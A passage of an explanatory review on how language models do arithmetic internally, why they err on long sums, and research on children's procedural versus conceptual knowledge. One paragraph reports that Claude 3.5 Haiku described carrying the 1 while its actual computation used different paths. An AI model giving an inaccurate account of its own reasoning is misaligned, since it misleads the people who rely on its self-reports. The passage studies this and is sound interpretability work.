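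If one mechanism serves all four tasks, its output in one task should work in another. Feucht and colleagues copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, where it should produce February. Across months, weekdays and hours, Llama converted such sums to the expected answer at least 40% of the time, and for months it did about as well as when it answered unaided. They also copied the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, and Llama gave the expected number over 60% of the time and never gave a month.

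That 60% includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for August plus six. Circles with periods up to 100 cannot distinguish 14 from 114, just as they cannot distinguish 95 from 195. The researchers suggest that Llama does not need to represent the hundreds when it works with months.

The transfers also help locate Llama's mistakes. Llama was always right about months when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the answer passed December. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transfer still produced the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

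Feucht and colleagues then picked out 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in each cluster together produce the sum's position on one circle, without needing another cluster's result. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that for 6 + 8, the period-5 cluster adds 1 and 3 to get 4, while the period-10 cluster adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which is position 4 on the period-10 circle.

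A neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities that it computes from its input. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one quantity from each of the numbers being added. One such neuron combines whether the hour is a multiple of 5 with whether the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The clock algorithm needs multiplication, so this partly fills the gap in stage 3. On ordinary sums, though, each quantity depended on both numbers.

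The researchers tested the circles by moving Llama's activity to the positions for a different sum. The answer changed to match, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Feucht and colleagues say the circles alone may not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the story compelling but incomplete. The steering shows that the circles can control the answer when they are unnaturally strong, but the results from switching neurons off are better evidence of what Llama normally does.

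Other models may rely on circles much less. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found the part of each model's activity that controls the answer and kept only the eleven directions closest to the circles. These directions recovered about 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Google's newer Gemma 4 12B. Steering by the circles produced the intended number 52% of the time in Llama but only about 5% of the time in Gemma, where the result was close to chance. Gemma had circular patterns too, so finding them in a model does not by itself show that the model uses them to add.

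Gemma seems to compute the whole answer before writing any of it. It writes one digit per token, and when Juan and colleagues replaced a stored 52 with 57, the 5 stayed the same and the digit after it changed. This worked in 77.6% of cases. Gemma may therefore have a general way to add that the four circles don't describe.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's fuller account in its online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, describes Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 by a method partway between a set of rules and a single computation. The researchers broke the model's activity into "features", patterns that each respond to a recognizable property of the input, and traced which features influenced which.

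On the path that estimates the sum, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. An estimate of 92 is close enough to identify 95 as the answer, because the next nearest number ending in 5 is 85.

The last-digit path gives the same result as addition on a circle with period 10. The researchers describe it as a lookup table, since the model has in effect memorized the sums of single digits. It is still an algorithm, because the school method uses the same table.

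The combination feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 given the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model also used its features for 4 + 5 as an intermediate step in (4 + 5) × 3. These features are therefore more general than the word "heuristic" might suggest.

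Neither path matches Claude's own account, in which it carried the 1. The researchers traced how Claude produced the 95 in the conversation where it gave that account and found the same two paths. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote but had to learn to add internally without such a guide. If so, Claude's account was procedural imitation, though its addition was not. The mismatch is not evidence that Claude can't carry out the column method when it writes out the steps.

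### Are these the same neurons?

The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues list include neurons for remainders and ranges, and circular representations of numbers would produce both. A neuron whose activation follows a wave of period 10 looks like a rule about last digits. One that follows a wave of period 100 with its peak at 65 is most active from about 50 to 80, so it looks like a range rule in a test limited to sums below 100. The two views could therefore be largely about the same neurons, which the first describes individually and the second describes as a system.

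The match isn't complete. A pure wave of period 100 would also peak at 165 and 265, whereas a true range rule would not repeat. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, where the difference should show, and still found range neurons. Such a neuron might combine a circle with the line, but that would need testing. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B look different from the ones they found in GPT-J. Llama may add on circles around layer 18, with later neurons using narrower rules to turn the result into a token. One direct test would be to label the 28 addition neurons using the heuristics catalogue.

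The rules are called a bag partly because they have no order, but this is only weak evidence that they aren't an algorithm. Arithmetic with remainders has no order either, since each remainder can be computed separately. To count as an algorithm, the rules must form a complete set. Each rule must give the right remainder for every pair of inputs, the remainders (with the line, if necessary) must leave only one possible answer, and there must be a fixed way to combine them, such as adding up scores and taking the highest. A bag of heuristics can fail any of these conditions and still give the right answer most of the time.

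McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm loosely, as a template that different networks can carry out in different ways, just as two programs can search a road network by the same strategy but store their lists differently. Under that definition, approximate waves can implement an algorithm if together they pick out the right answer. The modules in GPT-J and Llama come close to this for small numbers, although GPT-J's 80.5% accuracy shows how noisy the process can be.

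Methods that represent numbers with circles don't clearly meet the stricter standard of working for numbers of any size. The column method handles a longer number by repeating the same step. A code made of circles needs another circle, or a more precise line, each time the range grows. The logarithm in McCracken and colleagues' result means that few extra circles would be needed, but the network must have learned any new circle or added precision in training.

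The experiments on language models provide little evidence about whether this happens, because almost all of them used numbers up to about 100. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, only numbers up to 999 fit in a single token. For longer numbers, the model would also need a way to pass results between tokens, which a set of circles for each token doesn't provide.

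## The view that models know the procedure but make slips

The bag of heuristics and the clock are accounts of how a model does small sums in a single forward pass. A long sum takes many forward passes, and models that rarely get a small sum wrong often fail on long ones. One explanation is that they have the right procedure but carry it out unreliably. Someone who adds two 80-digit numbers by hand may well get a digit wrong, but that wouldn't mean they never learned to carry. In children's arithmetic, this kind of error is called a slip, while a wrong rule that a child applies consistently is called a "bug".

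Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue for this explanation. They separate planning a task (deciding on the steps) from executing it (carrying them out), and hold that other researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Even a small error rate is enough to ruin a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, its chance of completing t steps is p to the power t. The length at which its success rate falls to s is therefore

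$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. Two models that score almost the same on a one-step test can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can finish.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models the procedure and all the information needed to follow it. The prompt included a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and report the new total without writing any working.

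The researchers tested seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. All but the two smallest were close to perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers asked for only the lookup, or only the sum of two numbers, models stayed close to perfect over many turns. The models could do each part of a step but had trouble keeping track of the total while doing both.

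Accuracy per turn also fell as a run went on, so assuming a constant p overestimates accuracy over long runs. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varying how many were wrong, and checked whether it updated the total correctly at turn 100. An update counted as correct if it was right given the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a history with no errors, but they did worse as the number of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

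Self-conditioning is hard to explain if these errors are only slips. Adding to a wrong total is no harder than adding to a right one, so earlier errors would not affect a model that simply ran the procedure. These models did get less accurate after earlier errors, as would be expected if they partly imitate the text in front of them.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write a long chain of thought before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also greatly increased how many numbers a model could look up and add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. None of the large models tested could handle more than six without written working, but with it, in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

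### Mistakes in sums of up to 100 digits

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues, all at Google, published a study of plain addition. They asked seven models to add 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and to write just the answer. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models were already making a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

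Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left effectively adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 and gets 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

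A close-carry error is a wrong carry from a column whose sum, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10. In 234 + 525 = 759, the units add to 9, so there is nothing to carry, and a model that carries anyway writes 6 in the tens column instead of 5. In 234 + 526 = 760, the units add to 10, and a model that drops the carry writes 5 in the tens column instead of 6. Bie and colleagues looked only at the first wrong digit from the left, because one mistake often leads to others.

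| Model | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's errors came from misaligning the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

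Misalignment fits the slip view well. If a model's answer matches a shifted sum for six digits, the model must have added those digits correctly and handled the carries between them, but it paired the wrong digits.

The way numbers are split into tokens seems to be part of the cause. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which left no shorter token at the end. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 rose and fell every three digits, and both models most often shifted a number by three places, or one token. Gemini and Gemma, which read one digit per token, usually shifted numbers by one place, and their misalignment rates didn't follow this three-digit cycle. They also misaligned numbers more often overall, so longer tokens may help on balance.

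Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and it was the only system whose accuracy held up. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the program or because it copied the result wrongly.

### Newer models

Models released since then do much better, at least when they can write out their reasoning. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on 31 October 2026. The strongest ones had reasoning set to high and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. This table shows how many of the 20 sums each model got right.

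| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The top three also got every multiplication right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits. An informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, had already found in June 2026 that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of its multiplications right, the largest being nine digits by nine digits.

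These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from written reasoning, since Bie and colleagues had asked only for the answer. The samples are also small, so a model that gets 20 out of 20 could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%.

Running out of tokens caused 8 of Gemini's 11 failures at 1,000 digits and 17 of DeepSeek's 18. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer well within the token limit, and their wrong sums differed from the right ones in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit in a thousand looks like a slip, while a model that gets hundreds wrong may have lost its place. Mohsenvand didn't classify the errors.

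### A fixed chance of error at each close carry

If close-carry errors are slips, they should be scattered as if by chance. Bie and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. Suppose that a model errs at each close carry with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

When the digits are random, about one column in five is a close carry, so a sum with 15 of them is typically about 75 digits long. If the chance of an error at each close carry is 1%, the model gets 86% of such sums right, and if it is 5%, the model gets 46% right. A model that guessed at every close carry would get about one in 33,000 right. A model that fails on half of these sums must therefore decide the great majority of close carries correctly.

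The researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each model to match its observed error rate. The formula was bound to reproduce that rate, so the real test was where the first error fell. If errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is

$$p(1-p)^i$$

If p is 5%, the first error falls on the first close carry 5% of the time and on the fifteenth 2.4% of the time. The observed pattern was often near the predicted one, and it was nearest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, which fits their generally better accuracy on the lowest digits.

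### When the procedure is in the prompt

Tests of addition leave it unclear whether the model knows the procedure. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by putting every step in the prompt. Each problem starts with two numbers, and each step applies one of the four basic operations to two earlier values, for example "S5 = S4 / S2". The model must carry out all the steps and return the last value. Average accuracy across 15 models fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95 steps.

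A constant error rate per step would produce a much steeper decline than this. At a constant rate, a model that got 63% of five-step problems right would be making errors on 8.8% of steps. It would then get only about one in 6,500 of the 95-step problems right, whereas the observed average was one in five.

Averaging over models explains much of the gap. If one model errs on 1% of steps and another on 20%, the first gets 95% of five-step problems and 38% of 95-step problems right, while the second gets 33% and almost none. Their averages are 64% and 19%, close to the real figures, even though each model's error rate is constant. The real models differed at least this much, with overall accuracies from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b. Mixing easy and hard problems has the same effect, and models did about 35 percentage points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication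 and division.

Many failures are also unrelated to any particular step. Of the wrong results, 29% on five-step problems and 43% on 95-step problems contained no answer in the required format. On one problem whose answer is 8, Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 42, the number in the prompt's formatting example. The paper also includes a run in which the same model does every step of that problem correctly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) similarly had to restrict some experiments to four-digit sums because a related model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, often never finished its answers to six-digit ones.

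Conversely, a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Seven of the models made a mistake but still reached the right answer in 12 to 20% of problems. Some of these mistakes were probably small rounding errors, and others may have affected values that no later step used.

Panda and colleagues also checked the steps written out by the ten models that usually showed them. The average share of a procedure that a model completed before its first error fell from 89% with 5 steps to 28% with 95. Here a constant error rate of about 4% per step fits fairly well, since it would take the share from 89% to 25%. The match may be partly luck, because the averages again combine very different models.

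The most common first error was an arithmetic mistake. But skipped steps and wrong or swapped operands, which the researchers count as failures to track the state of the calculation, rose from 22.5% of first errors in short procedures to 36.3% in long ones. Accuracy also fell when steps used values from further back. Both results agree with what Sinha and colleagues found with running totals. The prompt stated every step, so none of these models failed for lack of instructions.

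### Noise that builds up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism for slips. At each step of a long sum, a model needs only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry, and its attention heads must ignore the rest. If they don't ignore them completely, each irrelevant token adds a small error, and the total grows with the length of the text. The model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold.

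Their formula for accuracy has two parameters. One, r, is a noise rate, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost perfect at length 10, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate per step that gave the same 63% at length 100 would give about 96% at length 10 and 40% at length 200. Accumulating noise thus produces a long stretch of near-perfect work followed by a steeper fall.

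Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results well, and they report that a constant error rate per token did not fit them. The formula also fitted tasks where the prompt supplied the algorithm, such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Accuracy still collapsed on long versions of the puzzle, even though the model only had to follow the given algorithm.

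If noisy attention causes the slips, labeling the digits should help. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, with a power of x marking each digit's place, and then multiply the polynomials. Flash then did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, did with an ordinary prompt. This supports the noisy-attention explanation, though the new prompt also gave Flash a different procedure to follow.

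The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for different lengths. When they had it apply a fixed algorithm to lists of digits and avoided the word "addition", its accuracy fitted the formula. So Pro could follow one method for all lengths, but apparently didn't when asked to add.

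### When an error counts as a slip

Bie and colleagues do not hold the slip view. They argue that today's models rely on error-prone strategies, although networks of this kind can in principle add exactly. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) gives this argument some support. An AI agent wrote an addition mechanism directly into the weights of two small Qwen models. The mechanism measures how long the numbers are and fetches the matching digits for each column, the steps that go wrong in a misalignment error. The altered models made no mistakes at any of the 30 lengths tested, including lengths beyond the 12 digits on which the agent could practise. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material got worse as the numbers grew. The architecture therefore does not make the errors unavoidable.

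*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) defines faithful execution of arithmetic procedures by the stricter standard, under which a model must also be correct on numbers longer than those in its training. By that definition, failure on long numbers shows that the procedure itself doesn't extend far enough, even if the model is nearly always right on short ones.

Part of this disagreement is about words. People slip because they are tired or distracted, but a network's weights are the same for every problem. Raju and Netrapalli use "noise" to mean the effect of weights that differ slightly from those of a network that would add perfectly, an effect that varies from one problem to the next. One could describe such a network as applying the right rule noisily or as having a slightly wrong rule. Asking what the errors depend on is more useful than choosing between these descriptions.

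Errors are more like slips if they depend on how much the model has to keep track of. The running-total experiment is good evidence of this dependence, because the same models could do each part of the task almost perfectly on its own. Mohsenvand removed nearly all the tracking. A small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, saw only three cells of a worked sum at a time, while ordinary software moved it from column to column. It got all 220 test problems right, including 1,000-digit sums. However, Mohsenvand had first trained it on all 2,446 three-cell views that could arise, and before that training it got only 12 of them right. The experiment shows that a model that does each step reliably can complete long sums when software keeps track of its position, but it doesn't show that the original model already knew the procedure.

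If errors depend on the kind of input, they more likely come from a gap in the rule than from slips. The errors on close carries, where a column adds to about 10, suggest such a gap. Someone who knows the column method but sometimes forgets to carry should forget about as often when a column adds to 14 as when it adds to 10. The models' errors clustered heavily at 9 and 10, as one would expect if they were estimating whether a carry was due.

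A steady error rate can't show whether a model is making slips, because a gap in its rule can produce one too. For example, a model might decide each carry by looking at the next two columns to the right, and guess when the digits in each add up to 9. It would get about 2.6% of close carries wrong in random sums, and its errors would look almost independent because the pairs of columns that make it guess turn up at random. It would still get about two thirds of sums with 15 close carries right. To detect the gap, one would have to put the same pair of these columns into many different sums. This model would get the carry wrong about half the time, while a model that made occasional slips would usually get it right.

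## What mathematics education means by procedural and conceptual knowledge

In the 1970s, psychologists were already distinguishing slips from faulty rules in schoolchildren's subtraction. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain why pupils make mistakes as well as identify them. They borrowed the word "bug" from programming to describe a small fault in an otherwise correct procedure.

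A well-known bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. On 542 − 289, a child with this bug works out 9 − 2, 8 − 4 and 5 − 2, and writes 347 instead of 253. The table compares this child with one who knows how to borrow but forgets, just once, to take one from the 7 in 703 − 458.

| Problem | Right answer | Child with the bug | Child who slips once |
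|---|---|---|---|
| 748 − 326 | 422 | 422 | 422 |
| 542 − 289 | 253 | 347 | 253 |
| 703 − 458 | 245 | 355 | 345 |
| 631 − 217 | 414 | 426 | 414 |

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, set a strict standard for calling an error a bug. Over an entire test, the proposed faulty procedure must predict which problems the child gets wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. No procedure predicts a slip, because the child didn't mean to make it. The close-carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in language models do not yet meet this standard, because the researchers could identify which columns were risky but not which of those a model would get wrong.

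A child with a bug can get many subtraction problems right. Suppose a child always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The problems have two-digit numbers, the first number has the larger tens digit, and the units digits are random. Borrowing is needed in 45% of these problems, so the child gets the other 55% right.

Teachers can also mistake a bug for carelessness. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his errors were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and dropped the units digit. He correctly turned a word problem into 2975 + 1828 but answered 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the answer and decided that he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils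 are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

Brown and VanLehn explain that bugs arise when a child with an incomplete procedure gets stuck and improvises. For example, a child who hasn't learned to borrow can't do 2 − 9, and may do 9 − 2 instead. Other bugs may come from the examples a child has seen. Brown and VanLehn mention the suggestion that some children borrow in every column because they once did a set of exercises that all needed borrowing. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, went further and argued that pupils learn arithmetic procedures mostly from examples, not by understanding the teacher's explanation. If so, children learn procedures somewhat as language models do.

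The bug account covers only some children, though. In *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, Orey and Burton (1992; not the Burton of the subtraction work) noted that the programs could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. The undiagnosed children's errors may come from slips, mixtures of bugs, or rules that change from day to day.

### Benny

Bugs produce wrong answers that someone might notice, but a wrong idea can also produce right answers. The best-known case is Benny, a twelve-year-old whom Erlwanger interviewed for *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973). In Benny's programme of individual study, pupils worked through booklets and took tests. An aide checked the answers against a key, and a pupil who scored 80% moved on. Benny was progressing faster than most of the class, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics.

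Benny multiplied .7 by .5 and got .35, which is right. When Erlwanger asked him for .3 + .4, he answered .07. Both times he treated the digits as whole numbers, then gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total. That rule is correct for multiplication, so his error would not have shown up on a page of multiplications. He turned fractions into decimals by adding the numerator and denominator and putting in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2, and 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5. None of this seemed odd to him. He could explain his methods and used them consistently.

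The marking helped produce these beliefs. Benny knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, but the key listed only one form, and the aide marked the other wrong. He concluded that answers which look different may really be the same "no matter what the key says", and applied this even to answers that were not equal. He thought 2 + .3 would be .5 as a decimal but 2 3/10 as a fraction. When he scored under 80%, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. He agreed with Erlwanger that finding answers was like a game, and called it a "wild goose chase".

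Benny is one child, and Erlwanger chose to write about him because he was surprising, so we can't tell from his case how common such children are. But it does show that a pupil can pass test after test with marks of 80% or more without understanding what a decimal is.

### Knowing what to do and knowing why

Benny had what the mathematics educator Richard Skemp called instrumental understanding, which means having a rule and being able to use it. Relational understanding means knowing both what to do and why. Skemp (1976) took both terms from Stieg Mellin-Olsen in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*. Skemp had previously dismissed instrumental understanding as "rules without reasons", but he came to accept that it is what many pupils and teachers mean by understanding.

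The difference appears when a question doesn't quite fit the rule. A student teacher asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, and the class answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why not square yards, they told him that area is always in square centimetres. Skemp also describes a boy who applied Benny's rule of counting decimal places to division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, when the answer is 8. Skemp did not think him stupid, because he was extending a method that had worked so far.

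Skemp preferred relational understanding but made a fair case for instrumental understanding. Rules, such as turning a fraction upside down to divide by it, are often easier to learn than the reasons for them. They also give pupils a page of right answers sooner, and even mathematicians often use them without thinking about why they work. He argued that relational understanding adapts to new tasks and is easier to remember, because one idea replaces many separate rules. He supported most of this with argument and classroom stories, not experiments.

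Most researchers now use the terms "conceptual knowledge" and "procedural knowledge", which a 1986 book edited by James Hiebert made popular. In its opening chapter, Hiebert and Lefevre describe conceptual knowledge as a connected web, in which the links matter as much as the separate facts. They describe procedural knowledge as familiarity with symbols and the conventions for writing them, together with rules for solving problems. Haapasalo and Kadijevich (2000) trace the term "conceptual competence" to Gelman and Meck, who in 1986 contrasted knowledge of principles with "procedural competence", the ability to carry out a procedure.

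Jon Star objected that these definitions combine what someone knows (a principle or a method) with how well they know it. His *Reconceptualizing Procedural Knowledge* (2005) called for a new focus on procedural knowledge, which he thought researchers had neglected. *Procedural and Conceptual Knowledge* (Star and Stylianides, 2013) explains that if conceptual knowledge is by definition richly connected, and procedural knowledge is a chain of steps, then there is no name for deep knowledge of methods or shallow knowledge of principles.

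Procedural knowledge can be flexible, as when a person knows several ways to solve an equation and picks the shortest for the case at hand. Conceptual knowledge can also be superficial, as when someone recites that multiplication distributes over addition without being able to use it. The National Academies' *Adding It Up* (2001), an influential American report, defines procedural fluency to include carrying out procedures flexibly and appropriately as well as accurately.

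Star's point matters for language models because people tend to assume that a system without concepts must follow procedures rigidly. A model might choose well among several methods for a sum, and so have deep procedural knowledge, but this would not show whether it has conceptual knowledge of why they work. A model might also state the principle of place value perfectly without using it in its calculations.

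### How researchers test for each kind

Procedural knowledge is fairly easy to test. Researchers give children problems of a type they have practised and count the right answers or the right methods.

To measure conceptual knowledge, researchers need tasks that the children have not practised. Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, call this a critical feature, because a child who already knows a procedure for a task can use it instead of working from a principle. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999), in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, used two such tasks to test whether children understood that the two sides of an equation are equal. In one, the children answered seven questions, such as what the equals sign means. In the other, they saw how pupils "at another school" had solved 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ and rated each method as very smart, kind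 of smart or not so smart. The score was the difference between the average ratings of the three correct methods and the three incorrect ones.

In a third kind of task, students adapt a known method to a problem with a new feature. Researchers disagree about which kind of knowledge this measures. Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star count small adaptations as part of procedural knowledge, whereas Rittle-Johnson and Alibali took children's failure to adapt a method as a sign that they didn't understand it well enough.

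Researchers define conceptual knowledge in several different ways, and many don't define it at all. In *Defining and measuring conceptual knowledge in mathematics*, Crooks and Alibali (2014) found that only 74 of 265 general works on conceptual knowledge explicitly defined it. They added 11 works that others had cited for their definitions and sorted the definitions in all 85 into six kinds, with some works falling under more than one.

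| Conceptual knowledge is knowledge of | Share of the 85 works |
|---|---|
| connections within a subject | 65% |
| general principles | 56% |
| the principles behind procedures | 28% |
| categories that organize the subject | 4% |
| what symbols mean | 2% |
| the structure of mathematics | 2% |

Crooks and Alibali also found that researchers' tasks did not always test what the researchers claimed. Crooks and Alibali proposed keeping two of the six meanings, general principles and the principles behind procedures. For column addition, the first would include knowing that the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum and the second would include knowing why a carried 1 goes into the next column, and a learner could know either without the other.

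Even with an agreed definition, whether a task is conceptual depends on who is doing it. Star and Stylianides discuss a question in which trainee teachers must state the general rule behind a pupil's method for finding a fraction between two others. The pupil adds the numerators and adds the denominators, so 1/2 and 3/4 give 4/6. A trainee who works out the rule from the pupil's examples is reasoning about fractions, but one who learned it years ago only has to remember it, and both may write the same answer.

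A right answer to a conceptual question can also be misleading. Many of the children in Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's study accepted that 7 + 2 = 2 + 7 makes sense, which is consistent with understanding that order doesn't matter in addition. But 62% of those children also accepted 5 − 3 = 3 − 5, so they may have been responding to seeing the same numbers on both sides. The researchers could find this out only by including a case like subtraction, where the principle fails.

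### Four accounts of how they are related

*Relations Among Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Procedural Flexibility in Two Samples* (Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star, 2011) describes four accounts of how one kind of knowledge affects the other, each with some evidence in its favour.

One account is that children learn concepts first and build procedures from them. Kindergarten children, for instance, can recognize that adding in a different order is a valid method before they use it themselves. Another is that children learn procedures first and gradually work out the principles behind them. For example, three- and four-year-olds can count correctly before they understand that it doesn't matter which object they count first.

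A third account treats procedural and conceptual knowledge as independent. Many children learn to subtract large numbers correctly but never seem to understand why the method works, and better teaching of the reasons does not always repair a faulty procedure. Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali (2001) proposed a fourth, iterative account in *Developing conceptual understanding and procedural skill in mathematics*, a study of how children learn decimals. They held that a gain in one kind of knowledge leads to a gain in the other, which then leads to a further gain in the first.

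Decades of studies failed to settle the matter, probably in part because the tests were poor. Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star describe an earlier study in which Schneider and Stern measured each kind of knowledge in four ways at three points in time. Their results supported any of the four accounts, depending on which pair of measures they compared. More than half of the variation in children's scores on each measure came from something other than the knowledge it was supposed to test, such as skill with words or diagrams, or chance.

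### Teaching the concept or the procedure

The most direct way to find out whether one kind of knowledge leads to the other is to teach only one and test both. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali did this with 86 American children aged about ten, using equations like 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. The answer is 9, but most children of this age write 15, the sum of all the numbers, or 12, the sum of those before the equals sign. They have seen thousands of sums in which the equals sign comes just before the answer, and take it to mean "adds up to".

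In a first test, 27 of the children solved at least one of two such equations and 59 solved neither. The researchers randomly assigned the 59 to a lesson on the concept, a lesson on a procedure or no lesson. They later excluded 11 who, it turned out, could solve the equations before their lesson. In the concept lesson, children heard that the numbers after the equals sign must add up to the same amount as those before it, but were given no method. In the procedure lesson, they heard that because there is a 3 on each side, they only need to add the 4 and the 5. Both lessons took a few minutes.

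The next day, all the children repeated the conceptual tasks and tried ten new problems. Unlike the lesson's problems, these had the blank in a different place, used multiplication instead of addition, or had no number that appeared on both sides.

| Result | Concept lesson (17 children) | Procedure lesson (15) | No lesson (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct method just after the lesson | 82% | 93% | not tested |
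| New problems right, out of 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Improved on questions about equality | 76% | 53% | 38% |
| Improved at judging methods | 71% | 53% | 31% |

Just after the lesson, the two taught groups did about equally well on problems like those in the lesson, so a teacher who gave only such problems would have had no reason to think that one group had learned more. On the new problems, the children who had learned the procedure mostly went back to their old wrong methods, while those who had learned the concept usually found a correct one.

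The untaught children did better on the new problems than those who had the procedure lesson, probably because four of the 16 already knew how to solve them. Those four got all ten right, and the other 12 averaged 0.25. The researchers had removed children who could already solve such equations from the taught groups but had no way to identify them in the untaught group.

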